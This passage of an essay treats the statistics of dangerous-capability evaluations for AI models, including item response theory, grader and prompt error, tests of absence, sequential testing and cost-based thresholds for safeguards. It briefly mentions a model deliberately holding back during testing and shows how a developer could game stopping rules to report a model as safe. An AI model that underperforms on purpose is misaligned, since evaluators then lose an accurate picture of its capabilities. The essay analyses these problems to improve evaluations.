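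Work on language models is less advanced. The Bayesian version of the Epoch Capabilities Index carries calibration error into each model's score because it fits everything jointly. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) adds uncertainty to an existing item response analysis of 12 language models and can confidently rank only 2 of the 66 pairs. However, its ability intervals leave out calibration error because they treat the item parameters as exact. A benchmark of 29,309 items would normally give very precise ability estimates, so the wide intervals may be due more to the approximation than to the data.

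Slopes seem harder to estimate reliably than difficulties. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used more than 100 language models to estimate item parameters separately for each translation of two benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark, agreement across languages was 0.54 on which items were hardest, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.18 on which had the steepest slopes. They didn't estimate how this affects a model's score, but since a success on a steep item counts for more, unreliable slopes would give some successes the wrong weight.

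### When the response curve is wrong

Even perfect difficulties don't help if success doesn't follow the assumed curve. Under the Rasch model, a very weak system almost always fails and a very strong one almost always succeeds. Mandujano Reyes uses a curve with two more parameters, a guessing rate c and a ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of solving any of the ten tasks by luck, so that c is 0.2. The ability at which it would solve seven on average then falls from 1.12 to 0.67, below the cut score. If instead a tenth of attempts fail whatever the model's ability, for example because the test environment crashes, d is 0.9 and that ability rises from 1.12 to 1.63. Seven successes are consistent with all three curves, and ten tasks are far too few to tell which is right.

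*On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data* analysed the PISA survey with 11 response models. For some countries, the average score varied more between response models than it did because of which pupils took part. Other errors are small in these national averages because the samples are large, so the choice of response model would account for a smaller share of the total error for one system on ten tasks. More runs wouldn't reduce the error from this choice, but more tasks would at least let the evaluator check the response model against the data. NIST lists such checks among the advantages of statistical models, along with the precision gained from their extra assumptions.

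### Mistakes in grading

Suppose a grader passes a share f of the failed attempts and rejects a share k of the successful ones. A model with a true success rate of p then has a measured rate of

p(1 − k) + (1 − p)f

If the grader passes 10% of failed attempts (f) and fails 5% of successful ones (k), a true success rate of 30% appears as 35.5%, and a true rate of 90% appears as 86.5%. Lenient mistakes therefore matter most on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. Adding runs and tasks makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this bias.

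Using several graders averages out their individual mistakes, so generalizability theory divides the grader terms by m, the number of graders. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the graders make, and copies of one language model probably share many mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents statistical software for small evaluations graded by language models. It also raises the question of whether users would ignore the uncertainty even if the statistics were well calibrated.

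With ten tasks, an evaluator can read all the attempts, and it's worth doing. The crossing probability of 0.32 drops to 0.14 if one of the seven successes turns out to be a failure, and rises to 0.56 if one of the three failures turns out to be a success.

### The wording of the prompt

A test normally presents each task in one wording, and another wording might have gone better or worse. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, describe the result on a question as

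result = true performance + effect of the wording + random error

where true performance is the average over all natural wordings of the question. The effect of the wording is the same on every run, so repeating the test leaves it in place. It might average out over many questions if their wordings varied independently, but one team usually writes a whole benchmark in a similar style.

Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight sets of questions, in the original wording and in many variations. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and question set, the original score differed systematically from the average over the variations, by as much as 15 percentage points. The original score was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, with no clear pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were less affected. Their largest difference was 8 points, for GPT-4.1 mini on a set of film recommendation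 questions.

On the ten-task test, 8 points is 0.8 of a task, or about half a unit of ability. It would be risky to apply that figure directly to a current agent. The study used short questions and models that are now old and weak, and an agent has other chances to work out what the task requires. But agents have an extra source of variation in the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its memory. Jo and Wilson's general equation has terms for the model's settings and for context such as the scaffold, although they measured only the effect of wording.

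The remedy is to use several wordings of each task and to resample each task with all its wordings together. Jo and Wilson also offer an adaptive test that needs only 4% to 27% of the questions for a similar standard error. Its formula treats 20 wordings of one question as 20 times as informative as one wording, which is correct only if no question suits the model unusually well or badly. Otherwise, it repeats the mistake of treating 1,000 runs of ten tasks as independent. The standard errors are therefore probably too small.

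### Errors that go only one way

An evaluator who can guess the size of the errors described so far can usually include them in the interval. Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, chance contributes 0.78, the estimated difficulties contribute 0.17, and the prompt contributes 0.24 if the typical wording effect is 4 points. Together they make 0.83, so the interval becomes only slightly wider.

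Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, by giving it good tools, enough time and clear instructions, and by dealing with refusals. When it falls short, the measured ability is too low, never too high. A model that holds back on purpose causes the same error. Widening the interval in both directions would be wrong, because it would also make lower abilities look more plausible.

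The answers alone don't reveal the problem. A model with a poor scaffold can fail the same three tasks on every run, and the results will look consistent. Lee and Harris note that bias can make a test less valid without making it less reliable.

Some of the shortfall depends on what counts as success. In the example with 100 runs, the model solved one task in only 40% of attempts, but over ten attempts it would almost certainly solve it at least once. Anyone who could try ten times and recognise a success would therefore get eight of the ten tasks out of this model, not seven. (To turn that into an ability, one would have to recalibrate the difficulties for ten attempts.)

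The size of the shortfall is unknown, so the evaluator can calculate what different sizes would imply. If the model's real ability exceeds its tested ability by some amount, it has crossed the threshold whenever its tested ability is no more than that amount below the cut score. The results below are for seven successes and the standard normal prior.

| Shortfall in ability | Probability that the real ability is at or above the cut score |
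|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.89 |

The evaluator needs to state separately how hard the team tried to elicit the capability and how large a shortfall it considers possible, because an interval calculated from the answers includes neither. Here a shortfall of about 0.3, equivalent to roughly half a task, would be enough to make crossing the threshold more likely than not.

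## How often will the decision be wrong, and how many tasks would it take to do better?

Educational testing has two measures of how well a test sorts people into groups. Classification accuracy is the probability that the verdict matches the truth. Classification consistency is the probability that two independent, equivalent tests give the same verdict. *Practical Issues in Estimating Classification Accuracy and Consistency with R Package cacIRT* (Lathrop, 2015) links accuracy to a test's validity and consistency to its reliability. A test can be consistent without being accurate, for example when poor elicitation makes a model capable of crossing the threshold score below it every time.

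Suppose the evaluator declares the threshold crossed if the model succeeds on at least seven of the ten tasks. Maximum likelihood and Warm's method both imply this rule when the cut score is 1.

### Error rates at each ability

Lee (2008), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, gives a general method for finding the errors. For a system of known ability, one computes the probability of every possible total score, then adds up the probabilities of the scores that lead to the wrong verdict. A standard recursion builds the distribution one task at a time. If P is the chance of solving the next task, then

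new chance of r successes = (old chance of r) × (1 − P) + (old chance of r − 1) × P

After ten rounds of this, the exact results for the rule of seven are as follows.

| True ability | Chance of "crossed" | Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance that two tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6% | 0.6% (false alarm) | 99% |
| 0 | 13% | 13% (false alarm) | 77% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 34% (false alarm) | 55% |
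| Just below 1 | 60% | 60% (false alarm) | 52% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% (miss) | 52% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 18% (miss) | 71% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% (miss) | 89% |
| 2.5 | 98% | 2% (miss) | 97% |

The chance of a wrong verdict is near zero when the model's true score is far below the cut score, and it climbs to 60% just below the cut. At the cut score it drops to 40%, because "crossed" is now the right answer, and it falls back toward zero as the true score rises further. Lee found the same pattern in data from a mathematics test and a science test, where accuracy and consistency were both lowest near the cut scores.

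The rule misses a system of ability 1.5 in 17.7% of tests. The error rate is below 5% only for systems with ability below about −0.4 or above about 2.1, so the test is unreliable over a wide range of abilities.

More tasks make this range narrower but can't eliminate it. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a similar result for factories that approve a production process if its estimated quality index reaches a fixed value. When the true index is exactly at that value, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. The range of true values around it that produce unstable verdicts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. An evaluator therefore has to choose the smallest distance from the cut score at which the test must classify a system reliably.

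### Averages over a population

*Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1993) describes a method that works for almost any kind of score. It uses the score's reliability to calculate an effective test length, the number of separate right-or-wrong items the test is equivalent to. It then estimates the distribution of true scores among the test takers and predicts how they would do on another version of the test. In most checks, the estimated accuracy and consistency of the classifications were within one percentage point of the actual values. But the method needs a population to supply the reliability and the distribution of true scores, so it can't be used for one AI model alone.

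The other two methods can work with a single test taker and need a population only for an overall average. *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees* (Rudner, 2001) treats the ability estimate as normally distributed around the true ability, with the standard error from item response theory. Lee's method uses the exact distribution of total scores instead.

A test can have high average accuracy over a population and still often be wrong near the threshold. If the abilities of the systems taking the ten-task test follow a standard normal distribution, the rule of seven classifies 84% of them correctly. Declaring every system below the threshold, whatever its answers, would also be right 84% of the time, because only 16% of the population has crossed it. Requiring eight successes would raise the accuracy to 88%, but the test would then miss a system of ability 1.5 in 45%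 of cases instead of 18%.

Rudner (2005), in *Expected Classification Accuracy*, estimated that a ten-item reading test from Maryland, which sorted pupils into five levels, placed 81% of them correctly. Halving the standard errors would have raised the accuracy to 91%. The testing agency recognised that individual scores would not be accurate enough and reported only group results.

### The verdict on one model

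To apply Rudner's or Lee's method to one test taker, Lathrop centres the error distribution on that person's result. For the model that solved seven of the ten tasks, the ability estimate is 1.12, and the verdict "crossed" has an estimated accuracy of 56% by Rudner's method and 66% by Lee's. The two methods nearly agree on long tests. On a 46-item test taken by more than 2,800 students, Lathrop got an average accuracy of 87.9% with Rudner's method and 87.5% with Lee's. A ten-task test has only eleven possible scores, so Rudner's smooth curve is a rough approximation and Lee's method is the better choice.

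The probability that this model has crossed the threshold, given its seven successes and a standard normal prior, is still 0.32. Neither of the two figures above is that probability. Lee's 66% is how often a system with a true ability of 1.12 would solve seven or more tasks, and "crossed" would be correct for that system by assumption. Error rates help in designing a test, but the crossing probability is more relevant once the model has taken it.

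Lee's method may also be slightly optimistic. It assumes that a repeated test would have tasks with exactly the same properties, while Livingston and Lewis's method in effect draws new tasks at random. On Lee's science test, the estimated accuracy was about 82% by Lee's method and 79% by Livingston and Lewis's.

### Claims that a capability is absent

Developers often want to show that a model can't do something. If a model fails all of n independent trials, the highest success rate p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

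(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten failures, p is 25.9%, so a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could plausibly fail ten times in a row. The exact interval given earlier for zero successes went up to 31% because it allowed for errors in both directions. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. This gives 30% for ten trials, which is a little too high, but is very accurate for a hundred.

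| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Which row applies depends on the success rate that defines the threshold. Under the convention of using the difficulty at which a model succeeds 10% of the time, a model exactly at the threshold would fail all ten tasks of that difficulty 35% of the time. If the threshold means a 50% success rate, ten straight failures would be very strong evidence that the model is below it.

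A test also needs power, meaning a good chance of clearing a model that is safe. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a 5% success rate, and the model's true rate is 1%. With 59 trials and no successes allowed, the test clears this model only 55% of the time. With 93 trials and one success allowed, it clears the model 76% of the time, and with 124 trials and two successes allowed, 87%. All three designs have at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is 5%.

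Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a one-sided test of whether the success rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests and power curves and apply them to published evaluations. Several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too little statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied. A developer can therefore report truthfully that a model never succeeded and still have weak evidence that the capability is absent.

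Even a well-powered test bounds the success rate only under the conditions tested. Better tools or prompts might raise it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper limits on capabilities. The 59 failures also have to come from different tasks, not repeated runs of one task.

### Rates and guarantees

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that a claim about an average success rate is much easier to support than a claim that something never happens. An evaluator can estimate a model's average performance on a fixed distribution of tasks by sampling tasks at random, and the guarantee on that estimate holds however the model works internally.

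If the model will work in several environments, such as different kinds of computer network, the evaluator needs an estimate for each. With m unrelated environments and a tolerated error of ε, the number of samples has to grow in proportion to m/ε². When the environments overlap, one sample can inform several estimates. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity V, which is small when a single way of sampling covers all the environments well. The number of samples then grows roughly as

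(1 + V) × log(m)/ε²

so going from 10 environments to 100 only doubles it, if V stays the same.

A small test can support a claim that a model succeeds on fewer than, say, 10% of tasks of some kind, but not a claim that it never succeeds. Suppose there are 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, and a model either never misbehaves or does so only on one randomly placed block of 101 inputs. An evaluator who tries 2,595 inputs will miss the whole block about three times in four, and then can't tell which kind of model it is. Wu and colleagues prove that this problem persists even when the model is a fairly simple circuit and the evaluator can choose each input based on earlier results. A guarantee about every possible input requires knowing something that links tested inputs to untested ones, and evaluators rarely know that much about a large language model.

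### Tasks placed at the cut score

For a system at the cut score, a Rasch task of the same difficulty gives the maximum 0.25 units of information, so n such tasks give a standard error of

1/√(n/4) = 2/√n

Sixteen tasks give 0.5, 64 give 0.25 and 400 give 0.1. Halving the error always takes four times as many tasks.

The next table shows how many tasks would keep misses and false alarms to 5% for models at a given distance from the cut score. All the tasks have a difficulty equal to the cut score, and the rule is to declare the threshold crossed if the model solves more than half.

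| Distance from the cut score | Success rate of a system that far above it | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 43 |
| 0.25 | 56% | about 173 |
| 0.1 | 52% | about 1,080 |

A few dozen well-chosen tasks can therefore identify systems that are half a unit or more from the threshold, which is much better than the original ten-task test. With the example's spread of difficulties, the test would need about one and a half times as many tasks. Rudner (2001) simulated a similar improvement for a population, where adding ten sharply discriminating items at the cut score raised a 50-item test's accuracy from 88.5% to 91.7%.

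Finding such tasks may be difficult. METR's enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and even if all of them were exactly at the cut score, the standard error would be 0.36. Calibration is also hard for a capability that no model has reached yet. If every existing model fails a task, the evaluator knows only that it is difficult, and has to estimate how difficult from human completion times or expert judgement.

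Choosing items well can save a lot of money when predicting general performance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) predicted language models' scores on 112 unseen benchmark tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, using only 16 items per model. When the method took each item's cost into account, it reached that accuracy with 85% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. But a 7-point error is about as large as the 6-point difference in success rate between a system at the cut score and one a quarter of a unit above it. The paper's main analysis also left out reasoning models, so the savings may differ for the models closest to dangerous thresholds.

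### Stopping when the answer is clear

A test need not have a fixed length. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after every observation. Educational testers use it in computerized classification tests, which keep giving questions until the computer can say "pass" or "fail". It works as follows:

1. Choose one ability below the cut score and one above it, for example 0.5 and 1.5. The range between them is the indifference zone, where the evaluator accepts that errors will be common.
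2. Choose the acceptable error rates, α for false alarms and β for misses.
3. After each task, divide the likelihood of all the answers so far at the higher ability by their likelihood at the lower one.
4. If the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α, declare the threshold crossed. If it is at most β/(1 − α), declare it not crossed. Otherwise, give another task.

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. If all the tasks are at the cut score, each success multiplies the ratio by 1.65 and each failure divides it by 1.65. The test therefore ends when the numbers of successes and failures differ by six.

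| True ability | Average number of tasks | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 50% |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 22 | 4.7% |
| 0 or 2 | 13 | 0.2% |

A fixed-length test with the same accuracy at abilities of 0.5 and 1.5 needs 43 tasks, so the sequential test uses about half as many on average. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low at the two chosen abilities needs fewer observations on average. For claims that a capability is absent, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the claim is true.

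However, the test is sometimes much longer than average. A system exactly at the cut score has a 29% chance of having no verdict after 43 tasks. An evaluator with only ten tasks would usually have to stop without a verdict. The same limits, applied to the final score on the original ten-task test, give "crossed" only for ten successes and "not crossed" only for three or fewer. The ratio for seven successes is 1.2, which is far from both limits.

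Eggen (2008), in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing*, simulated 5,000 test takers, each answering at most 25 items from a bank of 250 mathematics items. With error limits of 5% and a narrow indifference zone, the test used 23.2 items on average and classified 95.8% of people correctly. A zone about twice as wide reduced the average to 11.4 items, with 95.2% classified correctly. A rival method, which stops once a confidence interval excludes the cut score, averaged 15.4 items and classified 94.6% correctly. These items separated strong from weak test takers unusually well. Rasch items in a standard normal population would each provide only about 40% as much information. I therefore expect a sequential test of an AI model to need more than 11 tasks for similar accuracy.

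Thompson (2007), in *A Practitioner’s Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing*, recommends combining the sequential test with items at the cut score. Thompson's review found that errors in the estimated item parameters mostly make the test longer, not less accurate. Using the wrong response curve can be far worse. In one simulation where guessing was possible, using a one-parameter model that ignored it effectively lowered the cut score by 1.5 units.

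An evaluator can also stop a fixed test early, once the remaining tasks can't change the verdict. In the ten-task example, a model that has failed four tasks can no longer reach seven successes. Eggen describes a version that stops when the verdict is unlikely to change. It shortened a sequential test by a further 20% without reducing its accuracy.

Stopping early is only safe if the evaluator chose the stopping rule in advance. Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5, and a developer who wants to report that it is below the threshold gives it tasks at the cut score, stopping the first time failures outnumber successes. The developer will reach that point within ten tasks 55% of the time, and 61% of the time with no limit on the number of tasks.

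### Several thresholds at once

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, which makes at least one error more likely. Suppose a model has ability 0 in five areas, one unit below each threshold, and takes a test like the ten-task example in each area. Each test has a 13% chance of a false alarm, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%.

For claims of absence, the need to correct for multiple tests depends on whether the evaluator is making one overall claim or several separate ones. Suppose a developer may release a model without extra safeguards only if tests rule out each of ten capabilities at 95% confidence. If the model has even one of them at the threshold rate, the test for that capability will wrongly clear it at most 5% of the time. Because release requires all ten tests to clear the model, the overall clearance is also wrong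 at most 5% of the time, and no correction is necessary.

If each finding has its own consequence, such as removing one particular safeguard, the chance of at least one error does grow with the number of tests. A model that has all ten capabilities at the threshold rate could be wrongly cleared on at least one of them up to 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten. Ruling out a 5% success rate would then take 104 straight failures per capability instead of 59.

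Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also consider a correction based on the work of R. J. Simes. It ranks the tests' p-values, where each p-value is the probability of so few successes if the true success rate were at the threshold. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/m, the next with 2 × 5%/m, and so on. This is less strict than Bonferroni when several results are strong. On its own, though, it can show only that at least one capability is below its threshold, without identifying which.

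### Testing one model after another

A developer tests each new model, so a miss may not be final. Suppose successive models have abilities of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, and each takes a fresh test like the ten-task example. The fifth model is the first to cross the threshold. The first declaration of a crossing would come

- too early, on a model still below the threshold, 45% of the time
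- on the right model 33% of the time
- one model late 18% of the time
- two or more models late 4% of the time.

Repeated testing makes a very long delay unlikely here, but it also creates several chances of a false alarm before a model actually crosses the threshold. These figures also assume that the tests' errors are independent. If the developer reuses the same tasks, a peculiarity in them that made one model fail could also make its successors fail, and the delay could be much longer.

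Tests can also fall behind the models. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this mathematically by letting capability grow while evaluators keep testing. In one version, the evaluators lack the resources to build tests for more serious dangers, so the detection rate falls to 0.1 beyond a certain level. The chance of missing the threshold crossing altogether was about 0.1 in one scenario and 0.4 in another with a different detection rate at lower levels. These results are theoretical, not measured rates for any real developer, but they show that frequent testing doesn't make up for a shortage of suitable tasks.

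A model can also cross the threshold between tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that developers can't run evaluations constantly. If ability rises by half a unit between tests, a model that was 0.2 below the cut score at one test could be 0.3 above it by the next, and even a perfect test would detect the crossing only afterwards.

Repeating the test on the same model can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose the evaluator gives three independent ten-task tests and declares a crossing if any of them indicates one. The chance of missing a model of ability 1.5 falls from 18% to 0.6%, but the chance of a false alarm for a model of ability 0 rises from 13% to 35%. If the developer can instead run the test up to three times and keep any result that shows no crossing, the chance of a miss at ability 1.5 rises from 18% to 44%.

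## How sure should one be before acting as if a threshold has been crossed?

A rule that catches more of the models above a threshold also produces more false alarms. Choosing a rule therefore requires a judgment about how bad a missed model is compared with a false alarm, which statistics can't provide. Once someone puts even a rough number on that comparison, they can use simple algebra to calculate the probability at which to act.

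### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the crossing probability, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. An evaluator who declares the model below the threshold is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is pM. An evaluator who acts as if the model has crossed is wrong with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Acting is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

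p > F/(F + M)

Here M is the harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus the cost of those safeguards. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the equivalent rule for factories, where the costly mistake is approving a production process that falls short of its standard.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, safeguards are warranted when the crossing probability is above 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, they are warranted above 1/11, or about 0.09. The model that solved seven of the ten tasks has a crossing probability of 0.32 under the standard normal prior, so at that ratio it should get the safeguards, even though its EAP estimate of 0.72 is below the cut score of 1. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the expected loss is 3.2 without the safeguards and 0.68 with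 them.

The same line also minimizes total harm over many models. Suppose 1,000 systems from a standard normal population take the ten-task test, and a miss is again ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

| Add safeguards if the model solves | Misses | False alarms | Approximate total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never) | 159 | 0 | 1,590 |
| 8 or more | 73 | 45 | 770 |
| 7 or more | 33 | 130 | 460 |
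| 6 or more | 10 | 266 | 370 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 429 | 450 |
| (always) | 0 | 841 | 840 |

The rule with the lowest total loss puts safeguards on 266 models that don't need them. Compared with waiting for eight successes, it avoids 63 misses but adds 221 false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only twice as bad.

### When people dispute the costs

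Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm a miss or a false alarm would do. A miss might lead to a catastrophe or to nothing at all, and a false alarm costs money, delays useful work and annoys users whose harmless requests the model refuses. However, the people deciding only have to agree on whether the ratio of the first harm to the second is above or below the break-even point, (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

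| Tasks solved | Crossing probability | Safeguards are worth it if a miss costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 20 times a false alarm |
| 6 | 0.14 | 6 times |
| 7 | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.8 times |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.3 times |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.09 times |

Someone who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 300 times as bad should both want safeguards after seven successes, but only the second should want them after five.

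The formula also treats all misses as equally bad, although a model barely over the threshold is probably less dangerous than one far above it. Suppose instead that the harm from each mistake grows in proportion to the model's distance from the cut score. With seven successes, ability exceeds the cut score by 0.13 on average, counting zero when it doesn't, and falls short by 0.41 on average, counted the same way. A miss then has to be about 3.1 times as bad as a false alarm per unit of distance, instead of 2.1 times, to justify the safeguards, so they are still justified if a miss is ten times as bad.

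An extreme ratio makes the test nearly useless. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability that triggers safeguards is 0.001, and only a model that solves two tasks or fewer goes without them. Even a model of ability 0, a full unit below the threshold, solves five on average. The calculation also depends on the far tail of the posterior, where the assumed shape of the prior matters most and the test answers provide almost no information. Someone who accepts such a ratio should either want safeguards on every model or insist on a much better test.

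Different safeguards can be justified at different probabilities. The rule is equivalent to adding a safeguard when p exceeds the burden it imposes divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model above the threshold would cause two kinds of harm, each of 20 units. Closer monitoring prevents one and imposes a burden of 1 unit, while delaying the release prevents the other and imposes a burden of 10. Monitoring is then justified when p is above 0.05 and delay when p is above 0.5, so at 0.32 the developer should monitor the model more closely but release it on time. Developers can miss this option if they argue only about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

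### When the probability depends on the prior

The crossing probability is also open to dispute. For the model with seven successes, the six priors tried earlier gave crossing probabilities from 0.06 to 0.78. With the line at 0.5, about half of the priors lead to safeguards. With the line at 0.09, five of the six do, all except the one that was already very confident of an ability near 0.

The verdict can still depend on the prior when the cutoff is low, though. After six successes, the crossing probability is 0.14 with a prior mean of 0 and 0.05 with a prior mean of −1, so only the first exceeds the cutoff of 0.09.

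An evaluator who can't choose between two priors can average their results, giving more weight to the prior that better predicted the answers. Suppose the priors have means of 0 and 1, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator considered them equally plausible before the test. After seven successes, their weights should be about 40% and 60% respectively, and the averaged probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 0.46. Expected loss is proportional to this probability, so a rule that minimizes expected loss needs only the average. Doubt about the prior is not in itself a reason to change how high the probability must be before acting.

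A more cautious evaluator might use the highest crossing probability that any reasonable prior gives. This protects against a developer who picks a convenient prior. But someone can nearly always find a prior pessimistic enough to trigger safeguards, so the result depends on who decides which priors are reasonable.

### Who has to prove what

Most real decision rules don't specify how bad each kind of mistake would be. They still favour one mistake over the other, because each rule determines what happens when the evidence is weak. The table applies five such rules to the ten-task test, again with the standard normal prior.

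| Rule | Scores that lead to safeguards | Result for seven successes |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the point estimate: EAP at or above the cut score | 8 to 10 | No safeguards |
| Require proof of crossing: probability of at least 0.95 | None | No safeguards |
| Require proof of not crossing: probability of at most 0.05 | 6 to 10 | Safeguards |
| Keep a safety margin of one posterior standard deviation | 7 to 10 | Safeguards |
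| "Undecided" between 0.05 and 0.95 | None immediately | More testing |

Acting on the point estimate in practice treats wrongly deciding that a model has crossed the threshold as about equally bad as wrongly deciding that it hasn't, even though it seems to place the burden of proof on neither side. It also means that the choice of estimator can decide close cases. For example, acting on the maximum likelihood estimate would have meant applying safeguards to this model.

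Requiring proof that the model has crossed the threshold puts the burden on whoever wants the safeguards. Nobody could meet that burden with this test, since even ten successes give only a 0.92 probability that the model has crossed. Under such a rule, a developer benefits from running a short, imprecise test.

Requiring the developer to prove that a system has not crossed the threshold gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test. Compared with the EAP rule, this requirement lowers the chance of missing a system of ability 1.5 from 45% to 5%, but raises the chance of a false alarm for a system of ability 0 from 3% to 36%. A safety margin is a milder version of this requirement.

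In industry, the party that wants approval usually bears the burden of proof. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions*, describe a rule for approving a process only if the lower confidence bound of its quality index reaches the required value. In a test for dangerous capabilities, high scores are bad, so an evaluator who copied this rule unchanged would require proof that the model is dangerous. To require proof that it is safe, the evaluator would check that the upper confidence bound is below the threshold.

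"Undecided" is often the most honest verdict on ten tasks, but someone still has to decide how to treat the model while testing continues. If safeguards stay off, the developer benefits from delay, and the rule in effect requires proof that the model has crossed the threshold. If safeguards go on, the developer has a reason to finish the tests. The cost rule also limits how much more testing is worth. If safeguards are on after seven successes, the expected cost is 0.68 times the cost of a false alarm. Perfect knowledge would eliminate that expected cost, so no further test can be worth more than that.

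### Guard bands

People who inspect goods and instruments have long used safety margins. The standard guide, from an international committee on measurement (JCGM, 2012), distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The interval between the two is called the guard band.

One of the guide's examples is an environmental regulation that allows at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water. Suppose a laboratory's measurements have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it has no other information about the water. It wants at most a 5% probability that a sample it accepts is over the limit. Since 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, the acceptance limit is

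10 − 1.645 × 0.5 = 9.18

and the guard band is 0.82 wide. The laboratory rejects a sample that measures 9.6, although the probability that this water is legal is 79%.

The width of the band depends on more than measurement. JCGM makes the decision rule depend on the consequences of a wrong decision, and notes that a suitable economic model can be used to calculate the rule that minimises cost. Jiang and Yang describe guard bands as approximations to this cost-based rule.

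On the ten-task test, the guard band gives the same verdict as the cost rule at every score. For a line of 0.09, the band is 1.34 posterior standard deviations, or about 0.8, so the evaluator clears a model only if its EAP estimate is below about 0.2. Five successes give an estimate of 0.00 and six give 0.36, so the evaluator clears a model with five successes but not one with six. But a guard band of fixed width suits only one level of precision. A developer who cut the test to five tasks and kept the band at 0.8 would be accepting more risk without saying so.

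UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, also describes a "constrained" form of simple acceptance, in which the laboratory may compare its result directly with the limit only if the measurement uncertainty is small enough. For AI models, one could allow direct comparison with the cut score only when the standard error is at most 0.2. That would take at least 100 Rasch tasks, and more if their difficulties were not all at the cut score.

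### An IQ score of 71

The stakes are higher when a cut score is applied to people than to waste water, which a laboratory can usually sample again. American courts have had to apply one in deciding whether a prisoner could be executed. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled in Atkins v. Virginia that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities, but it largely left the states to define intellectual disability. Florida required a prisoner to show an IQ score of 70 or below before presenting any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, whom Florida had sentenced to death for murder, had a score of 71.

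The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4 in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that a score of 71 represents a range of 66 to 76 with 95% confidence, and that Florida had treated an imprecise measurement as final. When a score falls within the test's margin of error, the state must let the prisoner present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about how he copes with daily life. The Court left open whether Hall was disabled.

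Justice Alito's dissent expressed the majority's reasoning as probabilities. If someone scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2, there is about a 17% chance that their true IQ is 70 or below. For a score of 74, the chance is about 2.5%. Yet a state may require a prisoner to prove disability by a preponderance of the evidence, that is, to show a probability above 50%. Alito objected that a rule based on one or two standard errors transforms this burden of proof, and argued that legislatures should choose the confidence level.

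(These probabilities treat every IQ as equally plausible before the test. With the population's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 as the prior, the 17% becomes about 10%.)

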